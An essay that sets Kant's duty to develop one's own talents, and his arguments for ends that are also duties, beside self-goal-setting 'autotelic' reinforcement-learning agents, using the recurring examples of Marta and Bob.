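# Kant's duty of self-perfection and competence-driven motivation in AI

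## Two accounts of why an agent should improve itself

In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second half of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that people have a duty to develop their own abilities. He meant this as a moral requirement, not just sensible advice. In his view, someone who leaves all their talents unused falls short of the duty even if they are happy being idle.

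For quite different reasons, machine learning engineers have built programs that practise skills nobody has asked for. These programs, called autotelic agents (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end), choose their own goals, try to reach them, and compute their own reward for success. The engineers hope that such an agent will learn a broad range of skills, roughly as children do, without anyone specifying a task for each one.

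Kant's account is about what a person ought to do, while the engineers' is about what makes a program learn. Comparing them requires some terms from both.

### Kant's terms

Suppose Marta, who is forty, is deciding whether to learn Portuguese. She has a Portuguese mother-in-law and has said for years that she would like to speak the language.

Kant, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (Thomas Kingsmill Abbott's translation from the *Doctrine of Virtue*), defines an end as an object of choice whose representation leads a rational being to act to bring it about. Marta wishes to speak Portuguese, but speaking it will become her end only when the thought of it leads her to do something, such as enrolling in a class and keeping her Tuesdays free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains the difference as one of commitment, since a person can simply find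 a desire in herself but has to take up an end.

Kant adds that nobody can force another person to adopt an end. Marta's employer could order her to attend the class and threaten to fire her if she skipped it. She would then conjugate verbs as a means to the employer's end, but whether she made speaking Portuguese an end of her own would still be up to her. So if there are ends a person has a duty to adopt, only that person can constrain herself to adopt them.

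A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. It links an action to an end, in the general form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E." Marta's might be "When I have a free evening I will take classes, in order to talk with my mother-in-law in her own language." Another student may do exactly the same things on a different maxim. Kant morally assesses the maxim first and only then the behaviour.

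Imperatives tell an agent what it ought to do, and Kant sorts them by what they depend on. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because she has committed herself to some end. If Marta has resolved to take a job in Lisbon that requires Portuguese, she rationally ought to learn it. Kant scholars disagree over whether the command is "take the means" or "take the means or give up the end", but on either reading it no longer applies once she drops the Lisbon plan. Advice about happiness is a special case because Kant thinks everyone wants to be happy by natural necessity. But he also thinks happiness is too vague an aim to yield real commands, so "a new language would make you happier" is only counsel.

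A categorical imperative applies to anyone with a rational will, whatever their ends. Kant thinks there is one fundamental imperative of this kind, and its best-known formula tells people to act only on maxims that they could also will as universal laws. He also defends a general command to make oneself fit for whatever ends may arise. Learning Portuguese is one of countless ways to act on that command, but it could not itself be a categorical command, because many rational beings have no use for Portuguese.

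For Kant, a will is autonomous when it is a law to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a free state, whose citizens live under laws they made, directly or through representatives, rather than laws imposed by another people. A person is autonomous when the principles that bind her get their authority from her own rational will. In heteronomy, the will's law comes instead from some object the person wants. If Marta studies only for the sake of the Lisbon job, her "ought" binds her only because she wants the job. Kant doesn't object to learning languages for money, but he does object to moral theories on which every "ought" depends on a desire, because then no duty could bind a person who lacked the relevant desire.

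Suppose the job falls through and the mother-in-law moves to Ohio. Marta might still judge that she ought not to let her mind go to waste, on the grounds that no one who can choose ends should. She would then be acting on the sort of principle Kant has in mind. A self-given law in his sense must be valid for every rational will, so it is very different from a personal preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's first argument that human beings have such wills is dubious, and he later fell back on treating our being bound by morality as a "fact of reason". Any claim that rests on autonomy therefore has the same weakness.

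The last term is humanity, which for Kant means the capacity to set ends, not the species. "The power of proposing to ourselves an end is the characteristic of humanity," he writes, and he thinks animals lack it. Humanity in this sense is itself an end, but "end" can mean three things. Some ends are things to produce, such as a finished translation. Others are things not to act against, such as Marta's health, for the sake of which she doesn't study until four every morning. Others are things to cultivate, as speaking Portuguese is for someone who practises it. Humanity is an end in the last two senses. People must not act against it, and they must also cultivate it, which is the source of the duty to develop one's talents.

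### Agents that set their own goals

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, lands in a new state $s'$, and receives a number, the reward $R(s,a,s')$. In the usual set-up the agent has no access to the formula behind the reward, only to the numbers as they arrive. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, so as to raise the total

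$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_0$ is the next reward the agent receives, $r_1$ is the one after that, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less.

Engineers normally write $R$ as an external reward, which is tied to a task, such as a point for winning a game of chess. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the agent's own learning, such as how novel a situation is to it or how badly it predicted what came next. The idea is modeled on human play, since people, and infants especially, explore a great deal without external rewards. The word "intrinsic" describes what the reward measures, and an engineer usually still writes the formula.

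*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, divides intrinsic motivations into two families. Knowledge-based motivations concern prediction. For example, a robot arm pushes a coloured block across a table and earns a reward when the block slides further than its internal model predicted. The arm needs no representation of a goal for this. Competence-based motivations concern control. The arm first generates a goal, such as moving the red block to the far left corner, and earns a reward for achieving it. The human counterparts might be a tourist who likes overhearing unfamiliar words in Lisbon, and Marta, who resolves to order lunch without using English and then checks whether she managed it.

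The competence-based family is the one that invites comparison with Kant, and it depends on an exact notion of a goal. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair

$$g = (z_g, R_g).$$

The first member, $z_g$, is a compact representation of the goal, often a list of numbers. The second, $R_g$, is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. For the red block, $z_g$ could be the coordinates of the corner, and $R_g$ could return 1 when the block is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of those coordinates and 0 otherwise. Goals can also be sentences, such as "grow any blue object", with a classifier that checks whether the state of the world fits the sentence. An agent's goal space is the set of goals it can represent and choose from. Its competence at a goal is how reliably it achieves that goal, often measured by its success rate.

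The pair loosely resembles Kant's definition of an end, which also joins a representation to the activity of bringing the object about. But in Kant's definition the representation determines a will. In the program, $z_g$ is an extra input to the policy, and $R_g$ supplies the numbers that training uses to adjust the policy.

An autotelic agent is a learning agent that generates, selects and pursues its own goals. It starts in an environment with no reward function. It picks a goal from its goal space, acts, and stores what happened. It then relabels some of its attempts with the goals they actually achieved. For example, if the red block ended up in the wrong corner, the failed attempt still demonstrates how to get a block into that corner. Finally, the agent scores the attempts with its own achievement functions and updates its policy. More ambitious designs also update the goal representations,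 the achievement functions and the rule for choosing goals, and many choose goals by estimating where the agent's competence is changing fastest. Interest in self-monitoring has since spread to agents built on language models. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) includes continual assessment of an agent's own learning progress among the requirements for self-improvement.

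The extent to which an autotelic agent's goals are "its own" varies a lot. Colas and colleagues count an architecture as autotelic if the agent selects its goals, even if engineers supplied the representations, the range of possible goals and the achievement functions. Their treatment of Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, shows how little this definition requires. Agent57 automatically picks a setting that balances external against intrinsic reward at the start of each training episode. Its designers never described that setting as a goal. But if one reads it as a goal and counts the selecting mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 "becomes autotelic", even though only the description of the program has changed.

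### The resemblance, and the question it raises

Both accounts make capacity an aim before anyone knows what it will be used for. Under Kant's duty, Marta should cultivate her powers while she is still uncertain which ends she will adopt. Colas and colleagues do test autotelic agents on later tasks, but they treat the scores as a proxy and warn against making those tasks the explicit objective of the skill-discovery phase. By contrast, ordinary practical advice, such as "Learn Portuguese, you're moving to Lisbon," starts from the use and works back to the skill.

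A sceptic could reply that being ready for anything is just prudence under uncertainty, a hypothetical imperative with no particular end specified. That is probably a fair description of why an engineer would want such an agent. Kant explicitly rejects it for people, because he holds that they have a duty to develop their powers regardless of any advantage this brings. The "should" in "an agent should improve itself" therefore has two meanings. Kant means a reason that binds Marta, while the engineers mean a reason to build the agent a certain way, so the robot arm practises without being obliged to.

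If Kant is right about Marta, nobody else can give her an end, yet she is morally required to include her own development among her ends. Portuguese remains a discretionary end, which she may adopt or not. Her own perfection is an obligatory end, meaning an end that is also a duty, and Kant names only one other, the happiness of other people. The question is whether this shows that a self-governing agent is not free to choose whatever ends it likes.

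"Not free" has to mean "bound", since Marta can waste her talents, and Kant thinks duty makes sense only for beings who can break it. The question also combines the claim that a self-governing agent must adopt some ends with the stronger claim that it must reject others. An argument for the first claim is not automatically an argument for the second, since a person could work hard at her languages and her chemistry and use both as a poisoner.

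The comparison also depends on what "autonomy" means, and engineers use the word in several senses other than Kant's. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) start from the etymology, deciding one's own rules. They observe that an agent with no regard for human needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous, and they adopt a weaker sense, in which autonomy is the ability to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them from one's own signals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves "strong autonomy" for systems that set their own values as well as their own goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, regardless of where those goals came from.

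None of these definitions restricts what the goals may be. A robot that decides to stack blocks and one that decides to jam every door in the building could be equally autonomous on all three. Kant's sense of autonomy does restrict goals, because a law that must hold for every rational will cannot have just any content. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) classes Kantian views as "substantive" theories of autonomy, on which it matters what an agent values as well as how it came to value it. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that a program's autonomy limits its goals from the fact that it sets them itself.

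No published work seems to compare Kant's duty with competence-based motivation directly, so the claims that connect them, including the claim that they resemble each other, are inferences from work on other topics. Some of this work addresses related questions. Katharina Bauer applies the duty of self-perfection to drugs that enhance human cognition, and finds that it neither directly requires them nor clearly rules them out. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) derives duties to promote others' welfare and respect their autonomy from the universality of reasons. *Artificial Persons* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI systems can form and revise a conception of the good in the way that personhood requires, which is close to asking whether they have Kant's power to set ends.

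The closest work is *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which expresses in formal logic Kant's principle that one must treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. In one of its test cases, Bob could become a great artist and wonders whether it is permissible to be lazy instead. The formal definitions cannot determine whether it is. His laziness disadvantages nobody, so he is not treating anyone merely as a means. Making art and taking it easy would both benefit him, so the principle of promoting people's ends does not favor either. The paper leaves his case for further research.

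## Kant's argument that reason prescribes ends

Whether Bob may be lazy depends on whether there are any ends that a person has to adopt. In the introduction to the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant argues that there are, and he calls such an end "an end that is also a duty." This sounds like a contradiction, because a duty constrains people while an end is something they choose freely, so he first has to explain how an end can be a duty.

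### Constraint by others and constraint by oneself

Marta's employer can threaten her into attending a Portuguese class, but no threat, however harsh, can make learning Portuguese her end. For Kant, this follows from what an end is and doesn't depend on how stubborn people are. He holds that adopting an end is a free act, so if someone else could set Marta's end for her, her adopting it would be both free and not free.

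Marta might come to love the language after three months of compulsory classes, or a drug might make her crave practising it. Neither case is a counterexample, because the classes and the drug cause only a desire. She could treat the craving as a nuisance instead of adopting its object as an end.

People can nevertheless bind themselves. In Kant's view, duty exists only for beings who recognise the moral law and also have inclinations that pull against it. A holy being would have no such inclinations to constrain, so it would have no duties. When Marta makes herself study because she judges that she ought to, the constraint comes from her own reason, and she still sets the end herself.

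Kant's example is a man who refuses to give up some pleasure however much it harms him, but who gives it up at once, though reluctantly, when he sees that it would make him neglect an official duty or his sick father. According to Kant, the man proves his freedom in the highest degree because he cannot resist duty. One could object that being unable to resist sounds like compulsion, and that a strict upbringing might produce the same behaviour. Kant has to reply that the moral law is the law of the man's own reason, because otherwise duty would be just one more force acting on him.

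If this is right, the idea of an obligatory end is at least consistent. Kant adds that a consistent idea may still apply to nothing, so he needs a separate argument that obligatory ends exist.

### Why ethics cannot start from the ends people have

In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant covers duties that other people may enforce. If Marta rents a flat, she has to pay the rent whether she uses the flat for studying or for storing bicycles. Her landlord can take her to court if she doesn't pay, but her motive for paying is irrelevant. In law, as Kant describes it, everyone chooses their own ends, provided that each person's freedom of action is consistent with everyone else's under a universal law. He thinks reason can establish this condition without considering what anyone wants.

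Ethics can't start from the ends people already have, because rules for reaching those ends would be hypothetical imperatives, and Marta could escape any of them by giving up the end. Kant therefore starts from duty instead and asks which ends a person ought to adopt because of it, though no court can force anyone to adopt them.

Both halves of the book rest on the categorical imperative. Trampota (2013) explains in *The Concept and Necessity of an End in Ethics* that Kant gets a separate principle for each half by applying the imperative to outer freedom, the freedom to carry out one's ends, and to inner freedom, the freedom to set them. The principle for outer freedom binds everyone unconditionally without prescribing any ends, which poses a problem for Kant's main argument.

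### The first argument

Kant states the argument in a single dense paragraph. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Every action has an end.
2. Nobody can have an end without making it their own, so adopting an end is a free act and not an effect of nature.
3. If no end were a duty, every end would be valid for practical reason only as a means to some other end.
4. If every end were valid only as a means, a categorical imperative would be impossible.
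5. There is a categorical imperative. To deny this, Kant says, would destroy all moral philosophy.
6. Therefore some ends are duties.

The reasoning from step 3 onwards is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 3 and 4 but denies the conclusion has to give up the categorical imperative. Steps 1 and 2 are preliminary. Step 1 implies that anyone who acts on a moral command acts for some end, and step 2 makes ends something that could be commanded. Marta can adopt an end, but she can't make herself taller, so it would be pointless to command her to be taller.

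Kant then remarks that a principle that commands an end, rather than the means to one, commands unconditionally and so is a categorical imperative. That seems right, but he needs the converse. Even if every command to adopt an end is categorical, it doesn't follow that all, or even any, categorical commands are commands to adopt an end.

Step 3 looks false as it stands. Marta might play chess simply because she likes it, and then chess is neither a duty nor a means to anything. Kant could reply that she plays for the sake of her happiness. But then happiness is an end that is not a means, and he denies that one's own happiness is a duty, because everyone inevitably wants it. So even by his own account, at least one end is neither a duty nor a means.

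A more charitable reading takes "only as a means" to mean "only on the condition that the person wants something". Step 3 then becomes the claim that, if reason required no ends, every reason to pursue an end would depend on somebody's wants. Even this may be too strong. Reath (2011), in *Will, Obligatory Ends and the Completion of Practical Reason*, suggests that Kant overlooked a kind of value between the moral and the merely agreeable. Some activities might be good because they meet human needs and use human capacities, whatever a particular person prefers. Chess could be one of them, and Marta would still do nothing wrong by taking up the cello instead. Reath thinks this possibility is worth pursuing but doesn't claim to have established it. If he is right, some ends can be objectively good even if none are obligatory.

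### The objection that a formal limit would be enough

Step 4 faces a more serious objection. Suppose Marta can't afford the class and considers borrowing the fee from a friend, promising to repay it though she knows she will never be able to. Kant's universal-law test rules out this promise, because if everyone made such promises when short of money, nobody would believe them. The prohibition holds whatever she wants the money for, so it looks categorical, but it doesn't give her an end. Perhaps all of morality consists of such prohibitions. Then Marta would choose her own ends, and the moral law would only limit how she could pursue them.

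Much of this objection comes from Kant himself. He already describes law as a set of unconditional limits on people who choose their own ends. Later in the same introduction, he calls the universal-law requirement "only a negative principle" and says that maxims may be arbitrary as long as they meet it. He concludes that a positive law for maxims also requires an obligatory end. But this assumes that there is a positive law for maxims, which someone who thinks limits are enough will deny.

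Kant's earlier *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* has a similar difficulty. Trampota points out that in one passage Kant treats humanity as an end only in the negative sense, as something people must never act against, while his examples of developing one's talents and helping others seem to require positive ends. Two major commentators disagreed about this mismatch: Herbert Paton thought it was merely imprecise, but Lewis White Beck saw a tension running through all of Kant's moral philosophy. Trampota attributes it to Kant working in two stages. While searching for the highest moral principle, Kant sets aside every end that people might want to bring about. When he applies the principle to human beings, who always act for some end, he has to consider ends again.

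That explains why ends return, but not why any of them should be compulsory. A defender of Kant might appeal to step 1. If Marta refuses to make the false promise because it would be wrong, her refusal needs an end, and that end can't be the fee she has just passed up. So perhaps she can obey the moral law only if it also gives her an end. But she might take an extra shift at work to earn the fee. Her end is then unchanged, and the law has only ruled out one way of achieving it. If she refuses and does nothing else, her end may just be to comply with the law, which would be an end everyone has to have, though one with very little content. Kant says that the duty to act from duty concerns only the form of willing. He reserves the term "duty of virtue" for duties with a definite end of their own, such as other people's happiness.

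Another defence concerns temptation. Kant says that inclinations lead people towards ends that may conflict with duty, and that reason can guard against this only by setting a moral end against them. Trampota thinks this is why ethics needs obligatory ends, but he adds that needing them doesn't show that they are possible, or how they could be. The argument also doesn't settle which ends are obligatory. Concern for the friend she would be cheating might well stop Marta from lying, but it is hard to see which temptation she would resist by learning Portuguese.

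Another version of the argument relies on freedom. Herman (2007), in *Obligatory Ends*, takes Kant to argue that there would be no free actions without obligatory ends, because if every standard for choosing ends came from outside the will, reason would only serve desire. This version avoids step 4 but is hard to reconcile with step 2, which holds that adopting any end is a free act, even when inclination suggested the end. The freedom at issue must therefore be autonomy, which is more demanding, so this version shares the weakness of Kant's case for autonomous wills.

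Trampota also tries to explain how obligatory ends are possible. He thinks the decisive step is to treat the moral law as the law of one's own will, not just of wills in general. The question then changes from which maxims a person can have to which she should have. The result is what Kant calls the supreme principle of the doctrine of virtue, which is to act on a maxim whose ends everyone could have as a universal law. But "could have" sounds like a permission. Everyone could have the end of learning Portuguese, for example, but doing so is not a duty.

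To show that an end is required, Kant has to show that people can't consistently will its rejection. He tries to do this in the *Groundwork* by arguing that a rational person could not will that everyone neglect their talents or refuse to help others. Trampota observes that this derivation is indirect and takes some facts about human beings for granted, such as their need for one another's help. Even if the derivation works, ruling out the maxim "I will never develop my talents" doesn't require anyone to adopt the maxim "I will develop my talents". Bob, for example, may have drifted through his twenties without forming any policy about his talents, and so have adopted neither. Kant still needs an argument that a rational person must take some attitude to such ends.

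### The second argument

Kant thinks that he can't prove the principle of ethics, because it is a categorical imperative, but that he can justify it from the nature of pure practical reason, meaning reason that settles what to do without relying on desire. He describes this as "a faculty of assigning ends in general". Whatever can be an end for human beings, in relation to themselves or to one another, is therefore an end for pure practical reason. If it were indifferent to such ends, it would not determine anyone's maxims, because every maxim includes an end, and so it would not be practical. But pure reason can command an end only by making it a duty, so it makes some ends duties.

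Kant applies this to how people should regard themselves and others. He says it is not enough to avoid using anyone merely as a means, because someone could do that and still be indifferent to people. Everyone also has a duty to make human beings in general their end. That duty would count against Bob, who wrongs nobody by his laziness but takes no interest in his own capacities.

Taken literally, the argument includes too much, since someone's end could be to poison a neighbour, and Kant can't mean that reason endorses that. When he discusses the happiness of others, Kant says that a person makes only their permitted ends her own. The second argument probably needs the same restriction. On this reading, reason takes an interest in people as beings who set ends, and in their permissible ends.

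Someone who thinks reason need only set a formal limit on ends can still resist Kant's argument. Reason that vets ends is not indifferent to them, and it could shape people's maxims by rejecting some of the ends that desire suggests, much as a customs officer who inspects every crate helps determine what enters the country without ordering any of it. Kant's argument succeeds only if practical reason must also be a source of ends. The objector denies this, so calling practical reason a faculty of ends comes close to assuming the point in dispute.

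Kant does at least recognise that his principle of ethics adds something to the idea of freedom. He calls a principle analytic if one can establish it just by working out what its concepts contain, and synthetic if it goes beyond them. He thinks the basic principle of law is analytic. If Marta's landlord locks her in her flat and the police break down the door, they are using force against an obstacle to her freedom. One can see that such force is consistent with freedom just by thinking through the idea of freedom, whatever ends Marta and her landlord have. Kant considers the principle of ethics synthetic because it connects freedom with an end that people ought to have, and the idea of outer freedom contains no such end.

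So nobody could derive obligatory ends merely by analysing the words "action" and "end". The first argument doesn't rely on analysis alone, since step 5, the claim that there is a categorical imperative, is a substantial assumption. But when Kant explains how a synthetic principle of ethics is possible, he refers the reader to the section that contains the second argument. This suggests that he meant to rely more on the second argument than on the first.

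Kant's use of several arguments fits a little awkwardly with a rule he lays down later in the introduction, that a duty can have only one ground. If someone offers several proofs of the same duty, he says, then either none of them is valid or they are really proofs of different duties, and combining weak proofs does not make them strong. The fairest defence is probably that his arguments serve different purposes. The one about temptation explains why human beings need obligatory ends, the first numbered argument tries to show that there must be some, and the second tries to locate their source in practical reason.

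### Herman's repair

Herman agrees with the objector that universality is only a necessary condition of acting rationally and doesn't by itself tell anyone what to aim at. To answer the objection, she relies on what she calls a norm-constituted power, a power that a person has only because some standard defines it. One example is a teacher's power to assign grades, which is defined by the standard of merit. A teacher who grades by bribes or astrological signs misuses the power, but she has to exercise it to misuse it. A passer-by who scribbled a grade on an essay would not be grading at all.

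Herman thinks that the will is a power of this sort, and that its standard is acting for good reasons. A teacher can resign, but nobody can give up having a will and still act. Everyone who acts therefore has the end that Herman calls "will correctly", whether or not they care about it.

The rest of the argument starts from the claim that human beings don't will correctly by default. They overlook background assumptions in their maxims and wrongly treat their own case as special. Since anyone with an end must take the necessary means to it, people must guard against these errors, which can arise in every area of life. Herman says this requires abilities such as those to acquire information, imagine, deliberate and govern oneself, along with ways of living that don't undermine them. Developing and preserving such abilities is therefore an obligatory end. She admits that deriving a positive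 requirement from a mere limit looks like a trick, but denies that it is one.

An everyday case supports her. Without glasses, a driver with failing eyesight can't reliably obey a law against running red lights, so she has to get some if she keeps driving, even though the law doesn't mention glasses. Similarly, Marta can't reliably avoid unfair maxims if she never considers how her plans affect other people. So a purely formal limit is enough to give a fallible person something positive to do.

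The most contestable step is the claim that the will has a built-in standard. Reath contrasts this with what he calls the elective conception, on which the will only chooses among principles and has none of its own. He is confident that Herman has read Kant correctly but notes that she still has to show that the standard has enough content to guide choice. Some philosophers also think people can manage without such a standard. In Reath's account, Harry Frankfurt holds that some concerns go so deep in a person's identity that she is not free to abandon them, and that these give her unconditional reasons even though there is no objective value for her will to track. Marta's love for her children might be such a concern. However firmly it bound her, it wouldn't bind someone who lacked it.

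An opponent who rejects Herman's theory of the will still has to accept much of her conclusion. Herman does not put the point this way, but anyone who grants that there are unconditional limits on action, and that people sometimes cross them through carelessness or ignorance, should also grant that people ought to keep themselves capable of respecting those limits. Nobody can list in advance all the mistakes she might make, so this has to be a standing aim rather than a fixed set of precautions. An opponent who accepts formal limits but rejects required ends is therefore committed to one such end.

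The same strategy works less well for Kant's other obligatory end, the happiness of others. Herman again argues from what a person needs in order to will well. People depend on others who reason competently, and from infancy onwards they become capable agents only through healthy attachments, which involve caring how other people fare. Reath accepts that this leads to real concern for others, but he thinks it gives the wrong reason for that concern. Marta should care about her mother-in-law's happiness because her mother-in-law matters as much as she does, rather than because caring helps Marta reason well. He suggests arguing from the equal worth of persons instead, though he isn't sure that anyone could derive this worth from the end of willing correctly. Kant's second argument is a more natural basis for this duty, since it starts from human beings as ends.

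The best defence of the duty to improve oneself is the argument from fallibility. It doesn't depend on the faulty step 4, and it begins from a limit that the objector already accepts. But it still assumes that there are categorical requirements of some kind, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. It also supports a narrower duty than Kant's, which is to be ready for any end one may encounter. A driver who needs glasses to obey the law does not also need racing lessons. Similarly, Bob would have to keep his judgement in working order, but he would not yet have a duty to paint.

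## Why one's own capacities are such an end, and how much the duty asks

If Bob has a duty to develop his talents, as well as to keep his judgement in order, that duty has to come from an argument about talents. Kant gave three such arguments. Two are in the *Groundwork* (1785), where he applied two formulas of the categorical imperative to the example of a lazy man. The third is in the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), where he argued directly from the power to set ends.

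### A world of idlers

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a man who finds he has a talent. With some work it would make him useful for all sorts of purposes, but he is comfortable and would rather enjoy himself. He asks whether his maxim of neglecting his gifts agrees with duty.

A maxim can fail the universal-law test in two ways. Some maxims, such as that of making lying promises, make no sense as universal laws. Others make sense as laws, but nobody could consistently will that everyone follow them. For Kant, the first failure marks a strict duty and the second a wide one. The lazy man's maxim fails only in the second way. People who lived entirely for amusement could survive, and Kant, repeating a European stereotype of his day, cites the South Sea Islanders as an example. But Kant says the man can't will such a world, because as a rational being he "necessarily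 wills that all the faculties in him should be developed." Kant adds that these faculties are useful to him, and that nature gave them to him, for all kinds of possible aims.

The lazy man could deny that he wills any such thing. That denial is harder for Kant's next character, a prosperous man who refuses to help anyone, because he may well need help himself one day and a law of universal indifference would deprive him of it. It is less clear what the lazy man would lose. He can't know what he will want at fifty, so perhaps he has reason to keep some abilities in reserve. But that doesn't give him reason to want all of them, and nobody could develop them all. Baumann (2022), in *Enlightenment as perfection, perfection as enlightenment*, asks whether one person could be both a perfect boxer and a perfect violinist.

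The word "gave" suggests another reading, on which human faculties have natural purposes that we defeat by neglecting those faculties. According to the notes in Allen Wood's translation, Kant added the words "and given" only in the second edition. But this reading fits poorly with the rest of the book. A few pages later Kant insists that no moral law can rest on the particular natural predispositions of human beings, so natural purposes can hardly determine what a rational will must want.

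Robert Johnson, whose book *Self-Improvement* (2011) defends a duty to develop one's non-moral abilities, thinks the universal-law argument fails. According to Sorin Baiasu's review of the book, Johnson follows John Rawls's version of the test. Everyone necessarily wants to be happy, and a rational person wills the necessary means to what she wants, so she can't will a world that lacks those means. Marta might one day break her wrist and need somebody who can set it. But in a world where nobody made self-improvement an end, people would still learn surgery, for the salary or because they found bones interesting. Marta would get her wrist set, and the maxim would pass the test. That world would lack only people who care about their own development as such. Johnson thinks this lack of care is what is wrong with people who neglect themselves, because even if they have plenty of skills, they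 don't take themselves seriously enough.

Baiasu has two doubts about this. The first is that Johnson begins his book with five ways of failing oneself, and failing to adopt one's own perfection as an end isn't among them, so it is odd that so much now depends on it. The second, more serious doubt is about Johnson's use of the same reasoning against Kant's derivation of the duty to help others. Johnson argues that selfish people would often help one another anyway while pursuing their own plans. Baiasu replies that, for Kant, a person can't say in advance what will make her happy, so she can't know whether her plans will fit with other people's, and she can rely only on people who have adopted her ends on principle.

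This reply works better for the duty to help others than for the duty to develop one's talents. If Marta can't foresee her needs, she has reason to want the people around her to have many different skills, but they might develop those skills for money or out of curiosity about as reliably as they would on principle. Even if they wouldn't, the argument would show only that Marta must want other people to improve themselves for her benefit. Because a universal law applies to everyone, she would have to develop her own talents too, but the argument would give her a good reason to learn surgery for the sake of people who might need her, without showing that she owes it to herself.

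Baiasu also finds it surprising that one formula should justify the duty when another can't, because Kant calls them versions of the same law and recommends the universal-law formula for moral judgement. Wood's notes offer some evidence that the formulas do differ in this way. Wood thinks the universal-law test can disqualify particular maxims but can't establish a positive duty, except for beneficence, where everyone's wish for help supplies the missing premise. He counts fifteen other ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, including the duty to develop one's talents, and finds that Kant derives them all from humanity as an end. If Wood is right, Kant had by then stopped relying on the argument about a world of idlers.

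### Humanity as something to further

When Kant returns to the lazy man in the *Groundwork*, he starts instead from the principle of treating humanity as an end, in oneself as well as in others. He says an action must not only avoid conflict with humanity in one's own person but also harmonise with it. Human beings have predispositions to greater perfection, and someone who neglects them may preserve humanity in himself but does nothing to further it. Bob would damage his power to choose ends if he drank himself insensible every day, but merely dozing in a hammock leaves that power as it was.

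This argument is at least meant to establish a positive duty, and Baumann suggests that the means-and-ends version of the imperative may be the most promising basis for one. But if humanity already has absolute worth, it is unclear why it needs furthering. Marta's dignity doesn't rise when she passes a Portuguese exam. Kant says that skill and diligence in work have only "a market price", whereas morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. So the duty can't rest on the worth of the skills.

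Kant's treatment of other people suggests an answer. He says that if the idea of another person as an end is to have its full effect on me, I must make that person's ends my own as far as possible. Taking people seriously as beings with purposes therefore requires more than leaving them alone. By the same reasoning, if Marta takes herself seriously as someone with purposes, she will equip herself to pursue them. This version of the argument doesn't rely on natural purposes, although Kant's wording mentions "ends of nature".

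Johnson also relies on the humanity formula, but he doesn't ground obligation in the value of anything, and he regards this as the distinctively Kantian part of his theory. On Baiasu's account, Johnson argues that nobody can avoid using their rational nature, since even planning a lazy afternoon takes some reasoning. Everyone therefore has an obligation not to use it merely as a means, and Johnson thinks this obligation includes a duty of self-improvement. On this view, Bob uses his rational nature merely as a means to his own comfort.

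The last step is the disputable one. Under the formal analysis of Kant's principle that left Bob's case open, Bob uses nobody merely as a means, because his laziness puts nobody at a disadvantage. Johnson has to say that a person can use himself merely as a means without making himself worse off. This is plausible for someone who sells his vote, but less obvious for someone who naps.

Johnson claims that his approach has an advantage over its rivals. A consequentialist, who judges actions by the overall good they produce, can recommend self-improvement only when it has good results, and might tell Marta to pay for her gifted niece's lessons instead of her own. A perfectionist, who bases all morality on self-development, has to treat concern for other people as a kind of self-development. A virtue ethicist who asks what a fully virtuous person would do has the problem that a fully developed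 person has no developing left to do. This last objection seems too quick, since a virtue ethicist could ask what such a person would advise a beginner to do. But the first two explain why someone who believes in a duty of self-improvement might look for a different foundation for it.

### From setting ends to having the powers to pursue them

In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant uses "humanity" to mean the power to set ends. He argues that if humanity in one's own person is an end, then one has a duty to become worthy of it by acquiring "the power to carry out all sorts of possible ends". He also says that a person must work her way out of the crudeness of her nature, remedying her ignorance and correcting her errors, to be worthy of the humanity within her.

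The power to set ends differs from the power to carry them out, but Kant moves from one to the other in a single sentence. His definition of an end suggests how to justify this step, because an end has to lead a person to act. Suppose that Marta could barely read, remember or plan. She could still daydream about running a bakery, but she wouldn't act on the daydream because she would have no idea where to begin. Running a bakery would be a wish and not an end. So someone with very limited powers can't set many ends, let alone achieve them. A person who cares about her capacity to set ends therefore has to care about her other capacities too.

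This shows that she needs some abilities, though perhaps not many. A shepherd with a few skills can set himself plenty of ends, and he may be happier than a professor. Kant considers this possibility in *The Metaphysic of Ethics*, J. W. Semple's 1871 translation, which includes the main text of the *Doctrine of Virtue*. He grants that an uncultivated life might be more advantageous if Rousseau is right, but replies that the duty doesn't depend on advantage. Even someone who is satisfied with the abilities he was born with should base that satisfaction on reason. Because he can set ends, he should freely decide how far to develop his powers rather than leave their development to instinct.

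This is probably the best idea in the three arguments. It means that Bob's fault is never having decided how far to develop his powers, although he is the kind of being who could have, rather than being unable to paint. A shepherd who has thought about his gifts and concluded that he has what his life requires is in a much better position than Bob, even if they have the same skills. Kant seems to doubt that many people could honestly reach the shepherd's conclusion, but his reasoning doesn't rule it out.

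Kant sums up the requirement in a maxim: "Cultivate thy faculties of mind and body", so as to be fit for any end that might arise, while still "uncertain which of them may become thy own." Someone who knew every end she would ever have could acquire the skills for those and stop. But people are free to set new ends, so they have to prepare without knowing what those ends will be. Some critics object that this leaves perfection without definite content until somebody says which ends matter.

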